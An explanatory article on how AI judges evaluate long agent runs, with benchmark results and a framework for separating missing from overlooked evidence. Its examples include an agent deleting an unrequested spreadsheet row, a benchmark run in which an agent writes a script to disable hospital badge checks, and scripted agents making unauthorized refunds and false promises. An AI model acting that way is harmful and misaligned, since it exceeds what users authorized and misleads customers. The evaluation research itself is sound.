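# Compressing and summarizing long agent runs for AI judges

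## What does a judge of agent runs read, and why does it often not fit?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a browser, a command line or a whole desktop, that works on a task by acting, looking at the result and acting again. People who build and test agents need to know which attempts succeeded so they can score the agents and pick good examples for training new ones. A script can sometimes check the outcome, for instance by comparing a saved file with a reference copy, but this works badly when a task has several acceptable outcomes. Human review of long attempts is slow. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled every step of agents' attempts at 305 desktop tasks, and a single task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

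Many developers therefore give the job to a second language model, the *judge*. The judge reads the *trajectory*, or run, which is a record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in order. The judge then returns a *verdict*, usually "success" or "failure". An *observation* is whatever the environment returns to the agent, such as a screenshot, the text of a web page or the output of a command. A *step* is one action, with the reasoning before it and the observation after it.

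### A six-step run

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the March travel costs in expenses.xlsx, put the total in cell B14, and save a PDF copy in the Reports folder. The run goes as follows.

1. The agent opens the file. The screenshot shows five March travel costs, in rows 4 to 8.
2. It deletes row 6, a taxi fare with the same date and amount as row 5. Four rows remain on the screen.
3. It types a sum over rows 4 to 7 into B14, and a total appears.
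4. It saves the workbook.
5. It exports a PDF. The save dialog shows the Reports folder.
6. It reports that the total is in B14 and the PDF is in Reports.

Steps 3 to 6 look fine. The formula covers every remaining row, the PDF is where the user wanted it, and the closing message is accurate but incomplete. The verdict depends on the row the agent deleted in step 2. If the traveller took two taxis at the same price that day, the total is wrong. Even if the row was a true duplicate, the user didn't ask the agent to delete it and may need it back. A *side effect* is an unrequested change that makes an otherwise finished task unacceptable.

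A judge could catch the deletion in the screenshots (five rows, then four) or in the agent's reasoning, if the agent wrote that it was removing a duplicate. If the agent deleted the row by a stray click, its reasoning wouldn't mention the mistake, and the action log might contain little more than a pair of screen coordinates. Wang and colleagues had this problem with coordinates, so they drew each action on its screenshot for both the human annotators and the judges.

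*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) collects cases like this from recordings of people carrying out long desktop tasks. In a 115-step design task, the instruction called for a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then recolored and exported the design as instructed. In another task, which used a project board and a workplace chat, the recording included a message wrongly posted to a company-wide channel. As judges, Claude Opus 4.7 marked that run as a pass and GPT-5.5 marked it as a fail. The pentagon is still visible in the finished image, but a message to the wrong channel may appear in only one screenshot.

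### Tokens and context windows

A language model processes text as *tokens*, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, a help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages of text, or roughly 400 tokens a page.

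Context windows of about a million tokens are common among the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million for that model, which was released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input and the other 128,000 are for the answer. The window's size can also depend on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 5.5 has a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 has 500,000, and most older models have 200,000.

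Images use up the same window. OpenAI covers an image with squares of 32 by 32 pixels and, for most of its recent models, charges 1.2 tokens a square. A common screenshot size, 1920×1080 pixels, therefore costs

60 × 34 × 1.2 = 2,448 tokens,

or about six pages of text. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, uses squares of 28 pixels, so the same screenshot costs 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens on newer Claude models. Older ones shrink it first and use 1,560.

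### Where the length comes from

The OSWorld-Pro runs average 55.1 steps, and the judge's input for a run averages 144,566 tokens, or about 2,624 tokens a step. Each step has one 1920×1080 screenshot, so by OpenAI's formula about 93% of the input is images. The reasoning, the actions and the judge's instructions take up the remaining 176 or so tokens a step.

At the same rate, a run of 250 steps, the cap Wang and colleagues set when testing agents, needs about 656,000 tokens. AgentHorizon's recordings are longer on the whole. The median recording has 121 steps and would take about 317,000 tokens, while the longest has 358 steps and would take about 939,000. The longest would be within GPT-6 Astra's full context window but over the 922,000 tokens the model accepts as input. On a newer Claude model, that recording's screenshots alone would take 963,000 tokens.

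Images take up a much larger share of the record for some agents than for others. On OSWorld-Pro, the model Kimi K3 produced almost 126,000 tokens in an average of 42 steps. That is about 3,000 tokens a step, which is more than a screenshot takes up, so the text will take up more of the record than the images if all of that reasoning is kept. A coding agent may produce no screenshots, and its record fills up with tool outputs instead. At 400 tokens a page, a 100-page test log takes up 40,000 tokens. Web agents often receive the text of a page along with its image or instead of it, and that text includes menus and footers that have nothing to do with the task.

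Much of this material is repetition. A keystroke that changes one spreadsheet cell still produces a whole new screenshot, which uses as many tokens as the last one. Agents also get stuck. Wang and colleagues show a run in which Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions irrelevant to its goal. At the average rate, that is about 155,000 tokens, more than an entire average run. In the runs that their annotators labeled, only 59.8% of steps advanced any part of the task. Dropping the other steps would also remove evidence of errors such as a deleted taxi fare.

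Logging can lengthen the record further. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent's software typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If a log stores each of those requests in full, a 55-step run's first screenshot appears 55 times, and the log holds 1,540 screenshots in total. Removing these exact copies loses no information, so a developer should do it before trying riskier ways to shorten the run.

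### Three kinds of limit

The most obvious reason a run doesn't fit is the token limit. If the input is larger than the model accepts, the request fails or someone has to shorten the run. Screenshot resolution greatly affects the token count. Lù and colleagues shrank every screenshot to 512×332 pixels for judges that received the whole run at once. Under OpenAI's formula, each screenshot then takes 212 tokens, less than a tenth of what it takes at full size. For some models with shorter context windows, they also merged four frames into one image. A judge may not be able to read a cell value at that size.

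Price often matters well before the context window is full. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and a run with full-size screenshots passes that threshold after about 104 steps. At the $8 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reading a 250-step run once costs about $5.25.

Providers also limit the size of a request in bytes and the number of images in it, regardless of its token count. Wang and colleagues ran into these limits when they sent whole runs to a judge in single requests of up to 500 MB. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted the requests. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about payload size, number of images or context window. OpenAI now allows 512 MB and 1,500 images per request. Anthropic allows 128 MB and 600 images, or 100 images for models with a 200,000-token window. Google Cloud's *Image understanding*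 lists a limit of 3,000 images per prompt for Gemini.

The limit on bytes can be much tighter than the others. If the 500 MB came from a run of 250 steps, each screenshot took 2 MB, and a 128 MB request would hold only 64 of them, far below the 600 that the image limit allows. Developers can partly avoid the byte limit by uploading the images beforehand and referring to them by number, although Anthropic warns that requests with many large images may still fail. These engineering limits also change. An older version of Anthropic's guide allowed 100 images and 32 MB, so a failure that a paper reports may no longer occur a year later.

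A run can also fit in the model's context window but be long enough that the model reads it less reliably. The length at which this starts is harder to determine than the window's limit, because the judge returns a verdict either way, without an error message. A model with a million-token window may still fail to notice one missing row in 300 screenshots. The threshold presumably depends on the model and on whether the evidence fills the screen or sits in a single cell.

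Results in AgentHorizon hint at such a problem. Lù and colleagues distinguish a *direct judge*, which receives a fixed representation of the run in one request, from an *agentic judge*, which uses tools to open and search parts of the record. On the harder runs, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% as a direct judge and 80.9% as an agentic one. But the direct judge worked from the shrunken screenshots, so input length may not be the cause of the gap.

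### How to count a judge's mistakes

Those percentages are *balanced accuracy*, one of four measures that matter for comparing what judges read. The table shows these measures for two experiments in which Lù and colleagues removed part of the judge's input. The rates and kappa values are calculated from their published counts.

| | Instruction and action log, no screenshots | Action log and all screenshots, no instruction |
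|---|---|---|
| Successful runs that the judge passed | 205 of 251 | 246 of 251 |
| Failed runs that the judge passed | 181 of 273 | 273 of 273 |
| False positive rate | 66.3% | 100% |
| False negative rate | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57.7% | 49.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the judge marks as successful. The *false negative rate* is the share of successful runs that it marks as failed. False positives put bad examples into training data and make agents look better than they are, while false negatives throw away good examples and make agents look worse.

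Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on successful and on failed runs. Without screenshots, the judge was right about 81.7% of the successes and 33.7% of the failures, so its balanced accuracy was 57.7%. Plain accuracy can overstate how well a judge does when one class is larger. Of AgentHorizon's 1,373 items, 850 are failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would be right 62% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, as it would for any judge that always gives the same answer.

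*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the left column, the judge agreed with the reference labels on 297 of 524 runs, or 56.7%. It passed 73.7% of the runs, but only 47.9% of the runs were real successes. A judge that passed runs at random at the same rate would agree with the labels 49.0% of the time, so kappa is (0.567 − 0.490) / (1 − 0.490), or 0.15. By comparison, two people who independently labeled the same OSWorld-Pro steps reached between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the question.

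The right column also shows why the judge has to read the instruction. AgentHorizon's failures are recordings of competent runs that Lù and colleagues paired with the instruction for a slightly different task. Without the instruction, nothing in such a recording looks wrong, and the judge passed nearly everything.

### What a developer can do about a long run

A *compressed view* is a shortened version of the run that the judge gets instead of the full record. Some of the options below produce a compressed view, and others keep the full record but change how the judge reads it.

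- **Read everything:** send the full run in one request, if the limits allow it.
- **Cut:** drop part of the record by position or size, without regard to its content. This is *truncation*.
- **Shorten by rule:** apply fixed rules to the text, such as keeping error messages and collapsing repeated lines.
- **Summarize:** have a model write a *step summary* to stand in for one or more steps.
- **Select images:** score the screenshots for relevance and keep the best, the *key screenshots*.
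- **Split:** judge segments of the run separately and combine the partial results into one verdict, which is *hierarchical judging*.
- **Search:** leave the record on disk and let an agentic judge open the parts it wants.

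## How well do judges work when they read the whole run?

Giving the judge the full record is the simplest option and the baseline for the others. Two 2026 benchmarks tested judges this way, with results that seem to conflict. On Plan-RewardBench, the best judges pick the better of two runs about 70% of the time, and several do worse than guessing on the longest inputs. On OSWorld-Pro, a judge that reads an average of 144,566 tokens per run is almost as good as a human reviewer at telling which parts of a task the agent completed.

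### Choosing the better of two runs

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench from 1,171 pairs of text-only runs. Both runs in a pair start from the same request and set of tools. One is better than the other, so a judge that guesses will be right half the time.

They tested two ways of choosing the better run. A *pairwise* judge reads both runs in one prompt and names the better one. A *pointwise* reward model is trained to output a quality score. It reads each run separately, and the run with the higher score is chosen. Pairwise judges can be swayed by which run comes first, so they ran the judge on every pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

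The tasks test whether an agent refuses unsafe requests, notices when its tools don't fit the request, plans well, and recovers from tool errors. The worse run in each pair is a *hard negative*, meaning it looks good on the surface. About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by agents, with natural mistakes. The team made the rest by damaging good runs. Some changes followed fixed rules, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. For others, a model edited a few of the agent's messages but not the tool calls or responses.

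One pair of runs, set during a hospital computing crisis, is identical until the last reply. After many harmless requests, the user asks for a script that temporarily turns off a badge check on the hospital's tablets. In the better run, the agent refuses and suggests asking for an emergency exception. In the other, it writes the script. Judges often failed to penalize violations like this one when they followed a long stretch of helpful work.

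The table gives accuracy on the four sets of planning tasks, ordered by average run length, and the average accuracy over all seven sets in the benchmark.

| Judge or reward model | One request, easy (1,200 tokens) | Several requests, easy (3,400) | One request, hard (4,300) | Several requests, hard (6,500) | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (pairwise) | 84.6 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
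| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (pairwise) | 79.5 | 69.3 | 74.8 | 61.6 | 69.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (pairwise) | 81.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 47.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 (pairwise) | 83.9 | 64.0 | 62.2 | 45.8 | 68.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (pairwise) | 73.0 | 66.8 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-8B (pairwise) | 56.6 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 36.2 | 50.7 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (pointwise) | 79.9 | 70.3 | 74.1 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (pointwise) | 64.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 61.4 | 66.5 |

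GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus are less than two points apart overall, but on the longest planning tasks GPT-5 scores 45.8% and Qwen-Plus scores 68.8%. GPT-5 makes up the difference elsewhere, for instance on refusals, where it scores 84.8% and Qwen-Plus scores 55.9%. The longest planning set has only 73 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. GPT-5's score on that set is therefore compatible with guessing, but Qwen-Plus's isn't.

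Many of the errors that Wang, Hu and colleagues describe concern evidence that was in the prompt, so a complete record doesn't prevent them. When the user changed the request midway, weaker judges rewarded the agent for finishing the original plan. When a tool call failed, judges gave credit for a retry even if it repeated the same faulty call. Some judges also preferred agents that used a tool for no reason over agents that simply answered.

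The reference labels have a weakness too, because they come from language models. A panel of models scored every run, and a further check compared the two runs in each pair. Two people then independently picked the better run in 291 pairs. The kappa between the two people ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals, but it doesn't measure how well they agreed with the panel. If the panel misread some of the long runs, some of the judges' apparent errors on those runs are errors in the labels.

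A judge at this level can still be useful. In a separate test, an agent made four attempts at each task in BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool use, and a judge chose which attempt to submit. Choosing at random gave a score of 49.3%, and always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5%. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the score was 55.1%, which is about half of the possible gain over choosing at random.

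### What happens as the runs get longer

On Plan-RewardBench, accuracy is fairly stable for inputs below about 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several judges fall below chance. The accuracy of pairwise judges drops most steeply. Wang, Hu and colleagues think this is because these judges have to take in two runs at once. Pointwise reward models read one run at a time, and their accuracy declines more smoothly.

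That may be right, but the two groups differ in more than how much they read. The pairwise judges in this comparison are general-purpose models that write a critique and then choose, while the pointwise models produce only a number. To isolate the effect of the second run, someone would have to test the same model on single runs and on pairs.

The drop above 32,000 tokens is also probably based on few pairs. The longest run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, and the average is below 7,000 in every set, so an input can exceed 32,000 tokens only if at least one of its two runs is far longer than average. The published results don't include the number of pairs in each length band.

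The same results look quite different in the paper's appendix, which sorts them by number of turns. Turns seem to include every message in the record, including tool calls and responses.

| Turns | LLM judges (%) | Scalar reward models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

LLM judges do better on runs of 31 or more turns than on the shortest ones, while reward models fall almost to chance. The mix of tasks probably explains part of this. The shortest runs come mostly from tasks where no tool fits the request. These tasks average 2.2 turns and are hard for many judges, with GPT-5 at 69.7% and Qwen-Plus at 63.7%. A run with more turns also doesn't always have more tokens, since forty short messages can take up less space than one large tool response.

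### Is length the cause?

Plan-RewardBench doesn't isolate the effect of length on a judge's accuracy, because its longer tasks are also harder. It sorts planning tasks into easy and hard by the number of turns and by how complicated the user's constraints are. On tasks with one request, the average run grows from about 1,200 tokens in the easy set to 4,300 in the hard set, and GPT-5's accuracy falls by 22 points. Even in the hard set, a judge comparing two average runs reads less than 9,000 tokens, a small fraction of the context windows that leading models now have. GPT-5 therefore seems more likely to have had trouble with the comparison than with the amount of text. On tasks with several requests, Qwen-Plus scores about the same on the easy and hard sets, although the hard runs are almost twice as long.

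A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes only the amount of text around it. In a well-known early version, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), models used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) kept several simple tasks constant and lengthened the input. Performance fell unevenly, even when models only had to copy a series of repeated words. The three researchers work for Chroma, which makes retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in shorter inputs, but other researchers have found a similar effect.

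*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that length itself can harm performance. The researchers tested five models on math, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, well within the lengths they were supposed to handle. Placing the evidence right before the question didn't prevent the drop. As a remedy, the researchers had the model recite the evidence before solving the problem. A developer could try asking a judge to quote the decisive steps before it gives a verdict.

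These experiments show that a model can have all the evidence and still do worse because of the surrounding text. But they are more than a year old, and models have changed a lot since then, so they don't measure how large the effect is for a judge built on a leading model of late 2026.

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reported an even steeper decline for reward models. Four models had to choose the better of two answers to a question about a text. When the text was under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four chose correctly less than 50% of the time, and they didn't recover at greater lengths. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0% on a reasoning task at 128,000 tokens.

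A judge guessing between two choices should be right about half the time, so a score of 0% probably means that the model stopped giving usable answers. Tang and colleagues found that when the input was long, models often failed to follow the required answer format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. Some of the decline is therefore a failure to follow instructions, which a developer can detect and sometimes fix by asking again. The longer questions may also have been harder, because Tang and colleagues drew a separate set for each length.

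Training can help too. Tang and colleagues had a strong model judge a short input with only the important passages. They then put the irrelevant passages back and trained smaller models to give the same judgment on the longer text. With this and a further round of training, Qwen3-8B's average score on their benchmark rose from 31.3 to 43.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9 and random guessing would score 37.5, so the trained judge was still weak despite the improvement. The same padding method would make a good test of judges. A developer could add harmless steps to runs with known verdicts and see whether the judge's verdicts change.

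The effect of document length on judges' accuracy varies by dataset. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested four judges on six datasets, each divided into four groups by length. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets. On another, all four judges did best on the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer texts in a creative writing dataset, and results on medical reviews followed no consistent pattern.

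Chen and colleagues also tried giving the judge a reference answer on one of these datasets, where the task is to decide whether the final answer of a long analysis is correct. Average accuracy across all the models they tested rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. The reference answer made the input longer, but it gave the judge something to check against. When a judge does badly on long runs, a clearer account of what counts as success may help more than a shorter record.

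Length can also make a bad answer look good. In one of their cases, an answer of about 12,000 tokens gave extensive background on a chemistry program but only a few sentences on the user's problem. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. An agent's run could mislead a judge in the same way if it had dozens of competent steps but failed at the one that mattered.

Evidence can also become harder to find even when the judge reads the same amount. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested judges on collections of video. The judge always received 128 frames, but its accuracy fell steadily as the collection grew from 1 hour to 100. If the frames are evenly spaced, the judge sees one every 28 seconds in a one-hour video but only one every 47 minutes in a 100-hour collection, so it is likely to miss the relevant scene. Choosing frames by searching for the question's content recovered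 up to 10.5 points, while more thinking or sharper images barely helped. A larger context window would help if it let the judge see more frames, but it wouldn't remove the harm from surrounding text.

Some comparisons mix all of these causes. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges were more accurate on prompts that fit in their context windows than on prompts that were cut to fit. The cut prompts had lost information, but they were also the longest to begin with, and possibly the hardest.

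### A whole desktop run in one request

OSWorld-Pro is a better guide to current judges because it used recent models and labels from human annotators. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split each task into an average of about nine subgoals that the agent had to complete in order. For every step, the judge had to identify the subgoal the agent was working on. It also had to decide whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without reasoning before its answer, to independent human reviewers.

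| | Sol, no reasoning | Sol, maximum reasoning | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal the step works on | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasibility | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completion at this step | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Subgoals with the correct final status | 83.8 | 94.1 | 95.6 |

The first four rows are macro-F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of the judge's "yes" answers that were right with the share of true "yes" cases it found. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The last row is the percentage of subgoals that the judge correctly marked as completed or not completed by the end of the run.

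On that last measure, the judge comes within 1.5 points of the human reviewers. The annotators marked 65.3% of subgoals as completed, so a judge that always answered "completed" would score only that much, far below 94.1%. The measure is forgiving in that the judge can credit the wrong step and still get the final status right.

Small error rates also add up over a run. If errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in about 58% of runs with nine subgoals, and a human reviewer in about 67%. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, which would make both figures higher. A developer who needs one verdict for the whole run should measure the accuracy of that verdict directly.

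Feasibility is much harder for the judge. With maximum reasoning, Sol called a subgoal infeasible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators, so it found at most about a third of the infeasible cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the question is partly subjective. For instance, a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. They say the same about progress, since a step might add a feature to a program and also introduce a bug. But human reviewers scored above 91 on both questions, so ambiguity can explain only part of the gap.

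The two settings of Sol received the same input, but reasoning raised the score for completion at each step from 67.8 to 94.3. It lowered the score for feasibility, as the judge became more optimistic about what was possible. For a judge that misses completed subgoals, more reasoning may be worth trying before a shorter input. Smaller models also did fairly well. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna got 91.2% of subgoals right at about 5 cents a run, compared with 82 cents for Sol, so price alone isn't always a reason to compress.

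These results conflict with Plan-RewardBench less than the token counts suggest. Most of the OSWorld-Pro input is screenshots, and an average run has only about 9,700 tokens of text, roughly as much as a pair of medium-length runs on Plan-RewardBench. The OSWorld-Pro judges are also newer and answer a more concrete question. A finished slide is visible in a screenshot, while choosing the better of two plausible plans requires weighing many small differences.

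### Three ways to divide the reading

Wang, Zhang and colleagues arrived at the single request after trying two other designs.

The first design uses a separate question for each combination of step and subgoal, such as whether step 12 worked on subgoal 3. A yes leads to follow-up questions about feasibility, progress and completion. An average run needs about 500 questions, not counting the follow-ups. The requests can all run at the same time, but each contains only a single step, so the judge doesn't know what the agent did before it. The design also ignores the order of the subgoals.

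The second design used one request per step and gave the judge, as memory, a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had worked on. The judge could then use the rule that an agent either stays on its current subgoal or moves to the next. This design cut requests to about 55 for an average run, but each had to wait for the one before, which made judging much slower. An early mistake could also affect later answers, since the list contained the judge's own predictions.

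The team noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from earlier requests, so they combined the requests into one. The final prompt contains the reasoning, action and screenshot for every step in order, followed by the list of subgoals. The judge has to return an answer for each step. This may be part of why the single request works, because the judge can't skip part of the run as easily as when it only has to answer "success" or "failure".

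The designs also differ in what the judge can notice. In the expenses example, the only sign of the deleted taxi fare may be that one screenshot has five rows and the next has four. A judge that sees one step at a time can't compare them. The memory in the second design doesn't help, because it lists subgoals and not what was on the screen. Only the third design gives the judge both screenshots.

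It is unknown whether the third design is more accurate, because the published results cover only the final version. The reasons given for the change are the number of requests, the delay and the repeated information. The results also cover only one family of models. Other providers' models couldn't take requests of that size, so their failures don't show how well they would have judged.

The scores also don't measure how well a judge finds side effects. The questions are all about subgoals, so a judge could correctly mark the total, the saved workbook and the PDF as done without being asked about the deleted row. A developer who cares about such changes would need to add a question about them and test the answers separately.

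It is also unclear how accurate the judge is on the longest runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't break its accuracy down by length, and the longest run with human labels has 149 steps. They then used the same judge to score new agents that could take up to 250 steps. One of these, Minimax M3, averaged 201 steps and completed all feasible subgoals on only 28.9% of tasks, according to the judge. That low score may be accurate, but they hadn't checked the judge against human labels on runs that long.

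A judge's accuracy on short runs doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on long ones. Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap* that two of seven AI monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long sessions. A developer who plans to give a judge 200-step runs should have people label some runs of that length and use them to test the exact model that will do the judging.

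## How can missing evidence be told apart from overlooked evidence?

A judge that reads a compressed view can pass a faulty run either because the shortening removed the evidence of the fault (*missing* evidence) or because the judge didn't notice evidence that was in the view (*overlooked* evidence). In the expenses example, a judge that gets only the last two steps can't detect the deleted taxi fare, while one that gets all six screenshots could compare the rows but may not.

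Missing and overlooked evidence have different remedies, which partly conflict. Missing evidence calls for a longer or better chosen view of the run, but a shorter view may help when the judge overlooks evidence, as may a clearer instruction or a stronger model.

Researchers have counted both kinds of error in question answering. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a system chose which paragraphs to read before it answered, and 2,758 of its 6,000 answers didn't match the reference, though some of these were right but worded differently. The system had read every paragraph it needed in 1,510 of the mismatches and had skipped at least one in the other 1,248. With Claude Haiku 4.5, skipped paragraphs were involved in 37% of the errors on one dataset and 8% on another. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates the two kinds of error by checking whether the judge received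 all the evidence that human annotators considered sufficient.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the evidence was there. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that, in one dataset, models correctly answered more than 35% of the questions for which the supplied text was insufficient, probably because they had learned many of the answers in training. A judge's training doesn't cover whether a particular agent deleted a row, but the judge can still guess correctly from how such runs usually go. Sometimes even the full record lacks the evidence, and compressing it more carefully won't help. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose effects on files don't fully appear in the log.

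### A limit that applies to every judge

Missing evidence limits how accurate any judge can be. If a judge *flags* the runs it considers faulty, its *recall* is the share of faulty runs it flags. A *false alarm* is a flag on a clean run, which is a false negative in the earlier terms.

For any set A of possible views, let F(A) be the share of faulty runs whose view is in A, and C(A) the share of clean runs. The *total variation distance* between the two groups is the largest difference that any set can produce:

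distance = maximum over all A of |F(A) − C(A)|

It is 0 if the two groups of views have the same distribution and 1 if they have no view in common. Now let A be the set of views that the judge flags. Its recall is F(A) and its false alarm rate is C(A), so the gap between them can't exceed the distance. A judge that sometimes changes its answer on the same view behaves like an average of consistent judges, and the limit holds for it too. Balanced accuracy then has a limit as well:

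balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 ≤ (1 + distance) / 2

This is a standard result in statistics, and *Optimal Sketching for Trace Estimation* (2021), a paper on matrix algorithms, includes a short proof.

Suppose a compressed view of 100 faulty runs and 100 clean ones keeps the fault in 60 of the faulty runs. The other 40 look exactly like clean runs, so the distance is 0.6.

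| Judge | Recall | False alarms | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices every visible fault | 60% | 0% | 60 points | 80% |
| Notices 90% of visible faults | 54% | 0% | 54 points | 77% |
| Notices every visible fault, and also flags half of the views that look clean | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 65% |

The judge in the second row misses 46 faults. Forty of them are missing from the view, so a better judge could recover only the six that this one overlooks. The judge in the last row has the highest recall of the three, but it gets the extra 20 points by guessing.

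The example also shows when compression helps. If the same judge would notice only half of the faults in the full record, it does slightly better with a compressed view that loses 40% of them, provided it notices 90% of the rest.

A developer can't measure the distance by comparing a few hundred long logs. Almost every log is unique, so the two samples would share no views and the measured distance would be 1. Natural failures are also a problem because failed runs may be longer or come from harder tasks, and a judge could use those differences to tell them from successful runs even if the view omitted every fault.

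Comparing paired runs largely solves both problems. The developer starts from a clean run, inserts one fault, and compares the judge's flags on the two versions. *Paired discrimination* is the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they came from. On average, it can't exceed the share of pairs whose two views differ, because a judge has no basis for treating identical views differently.

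That share can still be an overestimate. In the expenses example, the final screenshot shows four rows with the deletion and five without it, so the views differ. But a judge that never saw the fifth row can't tell that it is missing.

### A support desk with known faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) builds pairs of this kind from a simulated customer-support desk, where a scripted agent follows a written procedure for refund requests. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. Then it refunds the authorized amount or passes the case on, and replies to the customer. The simulated payment system doesn't enforce the procedure, so a refund without an eligibility check goes through, as it might in a real payment system.

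A program makes each faulty run by changing one step and replaying the rest, so the later observations are consistent with the change. The 400 runs consist of 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six faults. Every label is exact because the program made the faults.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model from 2024. In one setup it read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and in the other it read every step and had to check each one against the procedure. Four of the faults leave the reply identical to the one in the clean run.

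| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply only: recall | Reply only: paired discrimination | Checking each step: recall | Checking each step: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 points |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
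| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Stops early | Yes | 100% | +66 | 96% | +96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +16 | 18% | +18 |

The reply-only judge's recall of 34% to 76% on the first four faults does not reflect any detection, because its input and verdicts were the same with and without the fault. It flagged certain replies whether or not the run had a fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent had correctly refused a refund because the purchase was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

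Subtracting the overall false alarm rate wouldn't have revealed this. The judge flagged 33% of all clean runs, so the subtraction still leaves an apparent 43 points of detection for unauthorized refunds. That gap exists because this fault can occur only in cases that the judge tended to flag anyway. The false alarm rate therefore has to be measured on the clean runs that the faulty runs came from.

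Mohammadi reran the reply-only test with the same model and runs but a newer version of the inference software. Recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

Across all six faults, 251 pairs had verdicts on both versions, and the reply differed in 100 of them. A judge that sees only the reply could therefore score at most about 40 out of 100. This one scored 16. Missing evidence accounts for about 60 of the 84 points it lost, and overlooked evidence for at most 24.

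### Overlooking evidence in plain view

The judge that checked each step caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It did much worse on the invented promises, even though its input included both the reply and the steps. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had canceled a subscription, but no step mentioned a cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

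Of the four invented sentences, the judge caught the one about an apology voucher all eight times, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it. Taking a majority vote of three judgments tripled the time and didn't help, because in most of the misses all three judgments were passes.

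Instructions can also cause a judge to overlook evidence. When the judge saw every step but had to decide only whether the reply was a good resolution, its paired discrimination on the four faults that don't change the reply fell from 100 points to 69. It still caught every improper refund, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. When the judge was told to check each step but couldn't see the steps, its paired discrimination stayed at about zero.

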